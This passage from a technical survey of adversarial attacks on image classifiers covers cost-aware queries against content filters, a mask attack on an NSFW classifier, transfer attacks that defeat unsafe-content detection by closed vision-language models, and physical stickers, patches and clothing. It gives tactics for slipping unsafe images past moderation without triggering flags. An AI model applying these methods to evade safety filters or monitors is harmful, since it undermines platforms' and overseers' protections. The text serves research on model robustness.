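| SimBA | 2% | 26% | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 47% | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 91% | 9% |
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 1% | 63% |

The coarser patterns survived compression better. JPEG discards fine detail, so it removes isolated changes to single pixels but leaves much of a large square intact. ECLIPSE resists compression because of its blur. Without it, fewer than 1% of its images remained adversarial after compression.

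Coarse patterns can also be easy to see. The Square Attack was the most visible of the four, and more than half of the ratings for it and for SimBA were "very much visible". The survey used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the smaller of the two in Liu and colleagues' commercial tests. A person who looked closely at the pictures from those tests might well have noticed something wrong, although their patterns differ from the Square Attack's. But the survey asked people to look for alterations, and a moderator who sees thousands of pictures a day may pay less attention.

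After compression, the "dog" score fell by less than 0.3 for 89% of the pictures. Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success" in all of these cases, which overstates the result. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, so a picture whose score then falls by 0.25 ends up at about 0.25, and "dog" may no longer be its top label.

Liu and colleagues' success rates on commercial services already include the effect of any compression those services apply. An attack can still fail if the image later goes through a step that the endpoint didn't apply, such as a platform compressing it again before running its own filter.

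### Queries that cost more than others

Most researchers compare attacks by total queries, which is reasonable for a customer who pays the same fee for each one. On a social platform, the queries are posts. An innocent post costs almost nothing, but a post that the filter flags may count against the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

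where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

The standard hard-label attacks make many flagged queries. In the ResNet-50 comparison, Debenedetti and colleagues treated the correct label as the flagged one. The flagged share of queries was 54% for HopSkipJump in the ℓ2 test, 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack. The shares are high because these attacks search close to the decision boundary, so their queries repeatedly land on the flagged side.

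An attacker can reduce the flagged share by approaching the boundary only from the safe side. Suppose the line between an unflagged picture and the flagged original has 1,000 steps:

| Search method | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | About 5 |
| Coarse steps, then fine steps | Up to about 63 | 2 |
| One step at a time | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

In the two-stage search, the attacker first takes coarse steps, each equal to about 32 single steps. After the first flagged query, the attacker returns to the last safe point and continues one step at a time. The totals in the table show that the method with the lowest total cost depends on how much a flagged query adds. It is bisection below about 18 times the base cost, the two-stage search between about 18 and 940 times, and searching one step at a time only above about 940 times.

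Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into several attacks. On the commercial NSFW detector, their version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. On the research models, it made about two to three times as many queries in total as the original, which is worthwhile if avoiding flagged queries matters more than keeping the total low. Their version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by less than half but made hundreds of times as many unflagged ones.

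Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, use the rules of the social network X to show how reducing flagged queries can backfire. They assume that X limits each account to 2,400 posts per day and suspends it after 10 violations. An ordinary attack, with half its posts flagged, would lose the account after about 20 posts. The modified HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Those 100 flagged posts would use up 10 accounts, but an attacker who opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit would need about 400 more for the unflagged posts.

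Salmani and colleagues instead choose each test point according to the ratio of the two costs. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the safe end instead of halfway. They also move the random test steps of attacks like HopSkipJump deeper into the safe region, so fewer cross the boundary. When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, ordinary bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

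Even the improved attacks may be too easy to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the account or send its posts for human review. Some defences also look for sequences of similar queries, whether or not the filter flags them.

An attacker may be able to avoid having posts flagged by running the search outside the target site. The NSFW endpoint in Debenedetti and colleagues' test charged the same for every query, because customers are expected to send it unsafe pictures. If a forum buys its filter from such a provider, an attacker could open an account with the provider, complete the search there and post only the finished picture. The forum would receive one upload and flag nothing. This works only if the attacker knows which service the forum uses and the forum adds no filter of its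 own.

### A "backdoor" in an image-safety classifier

Query attacks can also look for one change that works on many pictures. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe such an attack as a black-box backdoor. They mainly targeted an NSFW classifier from Falcons.ai, to try to make it sort photographs of faces by ethnicity, age or gender, which it had not been trained to do.

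The attacker places the same mask over every face. The mask divides the picture into rectangles and changes the brightness or colour of each one, or compresses or distorts it. The attacker assigns the face to one group if the classifier returns "NSFW" and to the other if it returns "normal". A genetic algorithm finds the mask by starting with 32 random masks, testing them on labelled faces, keeping and combining the best, and making random changes to the results.

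The masks worked moderately well. On 500 new faces, split evenly between the two groups in each task, guessing would be right half the time:

| Task | Accuracy of single masks in three runs | Accuracy of the three masks voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84% and 86% | 87% |
| Over 25, or 25 and under | 64% to 65% | 68% |
| Male or female | 64% to 66% | 69% |

"Backdoor" is a misleading name for this, because Cerreta and Costa change neither the training data nor the model. They say they activate behaviour the model already has. The mask is a fixed change to the input, like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. When it makes the classifier label an ordinary portrait "NSFW", the result is an adversarial example, except that the change is plainly visible.

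The mask is therefore in effect a reusable adversarial pattern. It is meant to cause an error on one group of faces and leave the label correct on the other, whereas such patterns are usually meant to cause errors on as many pictures as possible. The most similar technique is adversarial reprogramming, from 2019, in which one added pattern makes an image classifier perform a different task. Cerreta and Costa say their attack differs mainly in using black-box access and exploiting existing biases in the model.

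The search concentrates its random changes on the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier. The cited method for finding those parts uses the model's gradient, so the black-box claim needs some qualification. An attacker who can only query the model would have to find those parts another way or search without knowing them.

The number of queries would be a larger obstacle. Each run could take up to 32 masks × 800 faces × 1,000 rounds, or about 26 million queries. The researchers completed a run in about five hours on a computer with one graphics card, at roughly 1,400 queries a second. At $1 per thousand queries, the same run on a paid endpoint would cost about $26,000, and the provider would have many chances to notice it.

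Once an attacker has found the mask, however, each face takes only one query. Ordinary processing (shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the masked pictures) lowered the mask's accuracy by about two percentage points at most. This is consistent with Panebianco and colleagues' finding that coarse patterns survive compression better.

Cerreta and Costa tested the mask only on faces, so the experiment does not show that such a mask can get forbidden pictures past the filter. Its more useful result may concern the classifier's bias. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the search ended with white faces classified as "NSFW" and black faces as "normal". If the classifier had no existing bias, 12 independent runs would all agree about 1 time in 2,000. Cerreta and Costa treat this as a reason for further study, since the search itself might favour one direction.

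The attack is of little use to someone who only wants to sort faces. The search used 7,000 labelled photographs for each task, which would probably be enough to adapt an ordinary image model to do the same job more accurately.

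## Black-box attacks that transfer from another model

An attacker who cannot query the target, such as a driver passing a plate camera, can prepare an adversarial example on another model and hope it works on the target. This is a transfer attack, and the attacker's own model is called the surrogate. Because the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, the attacker can run any white-box attack on it.

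### How an error carries over

The linear classifier in the earlier example has 10,000 inputs and a score of 1, and changing one input by 0.02 moves the score by 0.0002. If the attacker has only a surrogate, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for 75% of the inputs, then 7,500 changes lower the target's score and 2,500 raise it. The score falls by a net 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1.0, which brings it to the boundary.

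With changes of 0.04, the surrogate would need to match only 62.5% of the signs. A poor copy of the target can therefore still be useful, especially if the attacker can make large changes.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that examples made on one network often fool another. But an attacker who wanted to train a surrogate needed a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided this by using the target to label the data. The attacker sees only labels and works as follows:

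1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

The new inputs in step 5 come from

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)ᵧ),

where y is the target's label for x, F(x)ᵧ is the surrogate's score for that label and λ is the step size. The formula resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to find informative training data. It moves each input in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so that the target's answers help to locate the boundary between labels. When Papernot and colleagues added random noise instead, the surrogate did not learn.

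Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker can save queries by generating new inputs from only a random sample in the later rounds. With 400 new inputs in each of the last three rounds, the total would be 2,000.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MetaMind, a company that trained networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and received access to a model of unknown design that was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. They then attacked it with two surrogates:

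| Starting pictures | Labels requested | Surrogate's accuracy | Altered digits the target misread (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from a standard test set | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second surrogate misclassified a third of ordinary digits, yet its adversarial examples worked almost as well. The surrogate's design mattered more than its accuracy. In a separate test of nine designs, between 43% and 76% of the examples transferred, and the best surrogate had the same design as the target.

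*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on digit classifiers that the researchers had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. They used 800 queries to train a logistic regression surrogate for each classifier, then used the surrogates to generate adversarial examples. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

These results showed that hiding a model's parameters is weak protection, but they are limited evidence about commercial image recognition today. An ε of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by nearly a third of the full brightness range, which is acceptable for digits because people can read them through heavy noise. Suya and colleagues note that this way of training surrogates fails on complex image tasks. Attackers can now download a public model trained on a very large image collection, which is easier than training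 their own.

### What improves transfer

A perturbation can exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share, much as a model can overfit its training data. Most improvements to transfer attacks try to prevent this.

The simplest way to improve transfer is to attack several surrogates at once and average their losses. Suppose a change to one pixel raises the loss by 3 on one surrogate but lowers it by 2 on each of two others. An attacker using only the first surrogate would keep the change, but an attacker using all three would reject it because the average loss falls by 0.33.

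Attackers also randomly crop, resize, shift or recolour the picture before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the exact position or brightness of each pixel. Gradient stabilization changes how each step is chosen. With momentum, for example, each step follows a running total of past gradients, so a pixel's value hardly changes if its gradient keeps switching sign, but keeps changing in the same direction if its gradient is small and steady.

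An attacker can also try changing the loss so that the attack alters features in the surrogate's internal layers, such as shapes and textures, instead of the label. Other models are more likely to share these features than the final layer, which depends on the surrogate's particular set of labels.

The attacker should also keep running the attack after the surrogate gives the wrong answer. In Suya and colleagues' tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success rate on the target kept rising with more steps, in one targeted attack from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attacker cannot see this improvement without querying the target, and the surrogate's loss does not reliably indicate when to stop.

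### Why targeted transfer is harder

A perturbation that makes the surrogate model label a dog as a cat may make the target model label it as a fox. The attack then succeeds if it was untargeted, but fails if its goal was the label "cat". This can happen because the same change can lower the score for "dog" in both models without making "cat" the highest-scoring class in both.

The MetaMind results show that an untargeted attack gives little control over which wrong label the target assigns. As ε grew, the target increasingly classified the altered digits as 4s and 8s, whatever the original digit. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reported that its method fooled Claude 3.5, Anthropic's model from 2024, 67% of the time but produced the chosen content only 26% of the time. For an earlier method, M-Attack, the figures were 52% and 7%.

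### Explanations of transfer

The example with 10,000 inputs shows how agreement between models lets an attack transfer, but not why separately trained models agree. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues pointed to the models' decision boundaries. If two boundaries lie close together in the directions that an attack uses, an input that crosses one will usually cross the other. Papernot and colleagues' finding that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's fits this account. However, the account mostly describes the agreement rather than explaining why it arises.

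In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because datasets contain patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and models learn these patterns because they improve accuracy. They altered pictures to fool a network, labeled each picture with the wrong class the network predicted, and trained a new network on these pictures. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary pictures much better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help distinguish the classes, and other models trained on similar data would probably learn them too.

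Fragile patterns are unlikely to fully explain transfer, because networks evidently also share features that are open to attack without being fragile. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates, even though adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile patterns and so should make transfer worse. The paper attributes this result to such networks' reliance on the same meaningful parts of a picture.

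Superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons, may explain why models share weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In its synthetic experiments, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more similar. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause transfer, but not that it is the main cause in large image models.

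*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes changing a model's input from changing its internal values directly. Suppose two networks compute the same score, but one stores the relevant information in its first neuron and the other in its second. A change to the input image affects both scores equally, but lowering the first neuron's value affects only the first network's score. The paper found the same difference in real image classifiers, where noise optimized on the raw input transferred but noise optimized on internal representations did not. Attacks with a loss on internal features can still transfer because they use those features only to choose a change to the input.

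*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested which similarities between surrogate and target matter. Transfer depended mainly on a shared basic network design for one attack and mainly on shared pretraining and training data for another, so no single measure of similarity is likely to predict transfer for every attack. The paper also warns that a low transfer rate may mean only that the surrogate was a bad match. An operator who tests with one unsuitable surrogate could easily mistake a vulnerable classifier for a robust one.

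### Attacks on closed vision-language models

Much recent work on transfer concerns vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which receive an image with a question and reply in text. A company can use one as a classifier by asking it, for example, whether an image is safe to publish.

Many such models process pictures with a pretrained vision encoder, which converts a picture into a list of features. A well-known public one is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker does not know which encoder a closed model uses, so they attack several public ones. They choose a source picture x to alter and a target picture xₜ that shows what the model should report, and then maximize

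(1/M) Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where M is the number of encoders, Eᵢ gives the features from encoder i, and sim measures how similar two sets of features are.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which adds random cropping to this method. At each of 300 steps, the attack enlarges a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture and adjusts it so that three versions of CLIP treat it as more similar to the target picture. When earlier attacks failed, their perturbations often looked like uniform noise. Cropping instead adds recognisable details of the target picture to many parts of the source picture.

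To measure success, Li and colleagues asked the model under attack to caption both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95 of 100 pictures. A stricter test used keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. GPT-4o's captions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, but matched all of them for only 13%. The 95 successes therefore include many captions that only roughly matched what the attacker wanted.

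Later researchers raised the threshold to 0.5 and tested newer models. The main examples are Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*. All the results below are for targeted attacks with ε = 16/255:

| Test | Judge and threshold | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
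|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Language model, above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Claude 3.5: 29% | Gemini 2.0: 78% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-4o, at least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Opus 5: 75.6% | 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen-3.8-27B, at least 0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

Newer models are clearly still vulnerable, but the table cannot show whether they are becoming more robust, because the attacks, pictures and judges also changed. The choice of pictures alone can greatly change the success rate. When Shahgir and colleagues switched to a different image collection, ObjectNet, their success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 36.8% to 17.3%.

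Claude seems to have become easier to attack after version 3.5. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), M-Attack succeeded against Claude 4.6 on 42.8% of pictures, using the same three surrogates and the stricter threshold of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a different attack that succeeded on 69.2% of pictures against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

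Better attacks also account for some of the high rates in 2026. Jia and colleagues vary the brightness and colour balance at each step and match local details as well as the whole picture. In a smaller test on six commercial models, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and to 69.2% without the local matching. Shahgir and colleagues reduced the number of steps needed by training a network to produce a good starting perturbation. On six open models, 50 further steps from that start worked slightly better than 300 steps from a random one.

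These papers often call the perturbations "imperceptible", which makes them sound smaller than they are. A budget of 16/255 lets an attack change every pixel by up to about 6% of the brightness range, slightly more than the 5% at which people often noticed other attacks in Panebianco and colleagues' survey. Nie and colleagues' own attack succeeded less often with smaller budgets. Its success rate on six commercial models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

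Nie and colleagues also tested a task much closer to real content filtering, asking two models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Their attack lowered the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. These rates do not depend on a judge's rating of captions. A platform that relied on either model alone would miss over 90% of unsafe pictures altered this way, and the attacker would not need to submit any test pictures.

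Asking the model to reason for longer does not reliably protect it. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest this is probably because the reasoning takes place in text, after the vision component has misread the picture.

The attacks can also work through consumer products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the standard browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, including a panda that all three described as a dog. The examples were selected, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

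Image attacks that change a caption can transfer between models, but some other image attacks do not. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites earlier findings that image jailbreaks, pictures designed to make a model break its safety rules, do not transfer between vision-language models. Attacks that change what a picture appears to show may transfer more easily because different encoders learn similar features for common objects.

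### Hybrid attacks

An attacker who can query the target may combine transfer with queries. In many such attacks, the attacker uses the surrogate to generate a starting image or to choose which changes to test. In others, the attacker uses the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, either by retraining it or, if it is an ensemble, by giving more weight to the models that best match the target.

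The simplest hybrid tries a transfer attack first and starts a query attack only if that fails. If a share t of the pictures transfer and the rest need N queries on average, the average cost is about

1 + (1 − t) · N.

In Suya and colleagues' test with four surrogates, this method reduced the Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117. If the pictures that did not transfer at the first attempt were of average difficulty, about 95% must have transferred. The provider would then have received only one query for most pictures, so a monitor that looks for long searches would not detect the attack on them.

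The test also showed that earlier research had compared the ODS-RGF attack unfairly with the Square Attack, because only ODS-RGF had used the four surrogates. In that comparison, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, far fewer than the Square Attack. With the same surrogates, the Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded on every picture, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

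Rankings of pure transfer attacks can be just as misleading, because researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps even though some attacks take much longer per step. Suya and colleagues found that SMI-FGSM slightly outperformed MIDI-FGSM when both ran for 100 steps. MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, though, and did better when both had the same computing time.

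## Physical attacks: making a perturbation survive the camera

Most of the attacks described so far edit the file that the model receives, which a driver passing a license plate camera cannot do. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which alter pixels after the camera takes the picture, from physical attacks, which alter the object or interfere with the camera as it takes the picture.

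### Between the object and the model

A pattern on a physical object has to survive several steps before it reaches the model:

| Step | Effect on the pattern |
|---|---|
| Printing | The printer shifts some colours and cannot produce others |
| Distance | Fine detail vanishes as the object fills fewer pixels |
| Angle | The pattern looks slanted or squashed, and a solid object hides part of it |
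| Lighting | Shadow, glare and darkness change its brightness and colour |
| Lens | Blur and distortion smear its edges |
| Sensor | Noise covers faint changes |
| Compression | JPEG and video formats discard fine detail |
| Cropping and resizing | The pattern lands on different pixels from the ones the attacker planned for |

Distance alone can destroy a fine pattern. A US stop sign is about 76 cm high. If it is far enough away to be only 32 pixels tall in the image, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of the sign, so a checkerboard of 1 cm squares blurs into an even grey.

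Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that the attacker controls only the object. A digital attack can also alter the background, but the background behind a real sign changes as the car moves. Attackers therefore tend to make large, visible changes to a small area instead of tiny changes to the whole picture.

### Photographed printouts

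Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), without designing the perturbations to survive the camera. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight. Software then cropped each picture out of the page. The table shows results for 102 randomly chosen images per attack, with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255. The last column is the share of successful digital attacks that failed after printing and photographing.

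| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was 71% to 80%, so all three attacks had some effect. But the attack that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective once the pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on subtler combinations of pixel values, which printing and photography disrupt. Consistent with this, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the errors from these attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid few.

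Later work suggests that even subtle changes can survive if the attacker models the distortion. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an attack that ignores the distortion only when computing gradients, like the earlier remedy for rounding. With budgets of 2 to 16 levels, the attack reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, which the software straightened before classifying them, so it is weak evidence about signs seen from a moving car.

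### Do changing viewpoints defeat the attack?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that these attacks were little threat to self-driving cars. A car approaching a sign photographs it from many distances and angles. If the pattern works from only a few of them, the car will recognise the sign most of the time.

In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

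The figures for 1.5 metres are weak evidence that the attack failed, because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs. Some coarser patterns, computed on a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. Goodfellow replied in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the patterns clearly did interfere with the detector. Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles.

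OpenAI published such a pattern within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% made the classifier label it correctly again. He then optimized the picture over many random sizes, rotations and positions, and the new version fooled the classifier throughout that range.

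### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let T be a distribution of transformations, such as random rotations and changes of lighting, and let τ be one transformation drawn from it. For an original x and a target label t, the attacker looks for the altered version x′ that maximizes

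E_{τ∼T}[log P(t | τ(x′))] − λ · E_{τ∼T}[d(τ(x′), τ(x))].

The first term is the average log-probability of the target label over all the views. The second penalises visible changes, where d measures the difference in colour between the two versions as the camera would capture them, and λ weights the penalty. At each step, the attacker draws a few random views, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average gradient. This is similar to averaging over several surrogate models in a transfer attack.

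Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a stop sign "speed limit" and has two candidate patterns. The table shows the probability of that label in three equally likely views:

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Close, straight on | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Far away | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| From the side | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average log-probability | −1.77 | −0.43 |

An attacker who optimizes only for the close view chooses A, which fails in the other two views. An attacker using EOT chooses B because its average is higher. The logarithm also penalizes complete failures heavily, so slightly better results in the other views cannot easily make up for one very bad view.

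For solid objects, the attacker changes the surface colours and treats rendering as part of τ. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also included random colour errors because their 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, using 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle", the randomly chosen target, in 82% of its photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and gave a correct label in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%, gave another wrong label in 31%, and gave a correct label in 10%.

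The turtle is strong evidence against the objection about angles but weaker evidence against the one about distance. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, while a car may first photograph a sign from dozens of metres away. EOT does not guarantee that the attack works for views outside T, and widening T generally requires a more visible perturbation.

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, measured how much the averaging helps. They attacked 1,000 pictures of traffic signs and then applied random changes of perspective, brightness and size. These changes undid 89.75% of the successful attacks made with the Carlini-Wagner method, but only 3.6% of those optimized over many views.

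### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined synthetic transformations with photographs of a real stop sign at different distances and angles, because simulation alone may miss some physical effects. They confined the changes to the parts of the sign where the classifier seemed most vulnerable and shaped them like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

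They attacked two sign classifiers that they had trained themselves, with full access to the models. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. In the drive-by tests, a car approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. All the figures are for targeted attacks that turn "stop" into a particular speed limit:

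| Change to the sign | Classifier trained on | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary percentages are imprecise because the samples were small; 80%, for example, means 12 photographs out of 15. The researchers also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the optimization. With partly random cropping, the average targeted success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. Most of the photographs that missed the target label were still misclassified, since the first classifier gave a wrong label, target or otherwise, 90% of the time and the second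 100%.

Lu and colleagues renewed their objection in October 2017. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that tight cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector has to locate the sign and often places its box slightly off-centre. They knew of no physical pattern that could fool a detector.

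That was a fair criticism of the experiment, but by December three of the four critics had built such patterns themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both detectors with physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) then adapted the sticker method to make the YOLO v2 object detector miss a stop sign. YOLO v2 predicts 1,805 boxes per picture, so the attack lowers the highest "stop sign" probability among them while varying the sign's simulated position, size and angle. Indoors, the detector missed the sign in about 85% of video frames with either a poster or stickers. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers.

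The poster also worked against Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of indoor frames and 40.2% of outdoor frames, although the attackers had not used that detector to design it. The objection was therefore wrong as a general claim, but a car might still recognize a sign that its detector finds in a third of frames, depending on how it combines results across frames. Tests on production vehicles are better evidence of whether it would.

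Sitawarin and colleagues altered harmless round logos and plain signs so that a recognition system would classify them as traffic signs. In drive-by tests with two samples of each type, the system gave the intended label in 95.24% of detected frames for the plain signs but only 56.60% for the logos. Their summary gives a success rate of over 95% for this kind of attack, which is true only of the plain signs.

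### Glasses, patches and clothing

Face recognition is an easier target in one respect, because people often face the camera at close range. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames. The frames cover only a small part of the picture, but the pattern can change the pixels there by a large amount. The attacker collects several photographs of their own face and finds one pattern that works across them all. A colour map corrects for the way the printer reproduces colours. Wei and colleagues describe two goals: dodging, in which the system fails to recognise the wearer, and impersonation, in which it identifies the wearer as a particular other person. The glasses could do both on face recognition models that Sharif and colleagues had access to.

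Athalye and colleagues point out that this pattern works for head-on portraits but not for a wide range of viewpoints. Later researchers tried hats, make-up and stickers. For attacks on commercial face recognition services that answer queries, Wei and colleagues cite a method that optimized a patch's position and pattern together, which reduced the number of queries from thousands to dozens.

Eyeglass frames still depend on the wearer's face. Brown and colleagues used EOT in 2017 to make a patch that works in almost any scene. The attacker averages over different background pictures as well as different positions, sizes and angles:

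maximize E_{x, τ}[log P(t | x with τ(p) pasted in)],

where p is the patch, x is a random background and τ sets how the patch appears. Unlike a universal perturbation, which changes every pixel slightly, a patch replaces a small region completely. The attacker can print it in advance and place it beside an object without touching the object. A classifier that returns only one label has to choose between the objects in a picture, and the patch is designed to win. This doesn't by itself hide anything from a detector, which can report the patch and the object next to it separately.

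Clothing designed to evade person detectors therefore has a different goal, which is to lower the confidence of every box that covers the wearer, as with the disappearing stop sign. The pattern also has to work when the fabric stretches and folds, and when an arm covers part of it. Early examples include the "Adversarial T-shirt" and "invisibility cloak" studies that *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) cites. Such clothing may hide a person from the software, but a bold printed pattern can make the same person easier for a human guard to remember.

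### Attacks with light

Paint and paper mostly exploit the learned model. Attacks with light, repeated patterns and heat can also exploit the equipment that forms the picture or measures distance:

| Attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Pattern projected onto a face or object | Learned model |
| Pulsed light at a high-dynamic-range camera | How the camera combines exposures |
| Stripes in front of a stereo camera | How the system matches two pictures, with or without a learned model |
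| Hot or cold patches on clothing | Learned model |
| Heat source in view of a thermal camera | Lens, calibration and contrast adjustment |

Projected patterns work much like printed ones, but the attacker can change them at any time and leaves nothing on the object. Wei and colleagues cite an attack that projected patterns onto faces with ordinary projectors. Other light reduces a projected pattern's contrast, so bright sunshine should weaken the attack.

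Many high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, using short exposures for bright areas and long ones for shadows. This works only if the light stays steady. If a bright pulse falls in the long exposure but misses the short one, the two record the scene under different lighting, and the merged picture may come out too dark or too bright.
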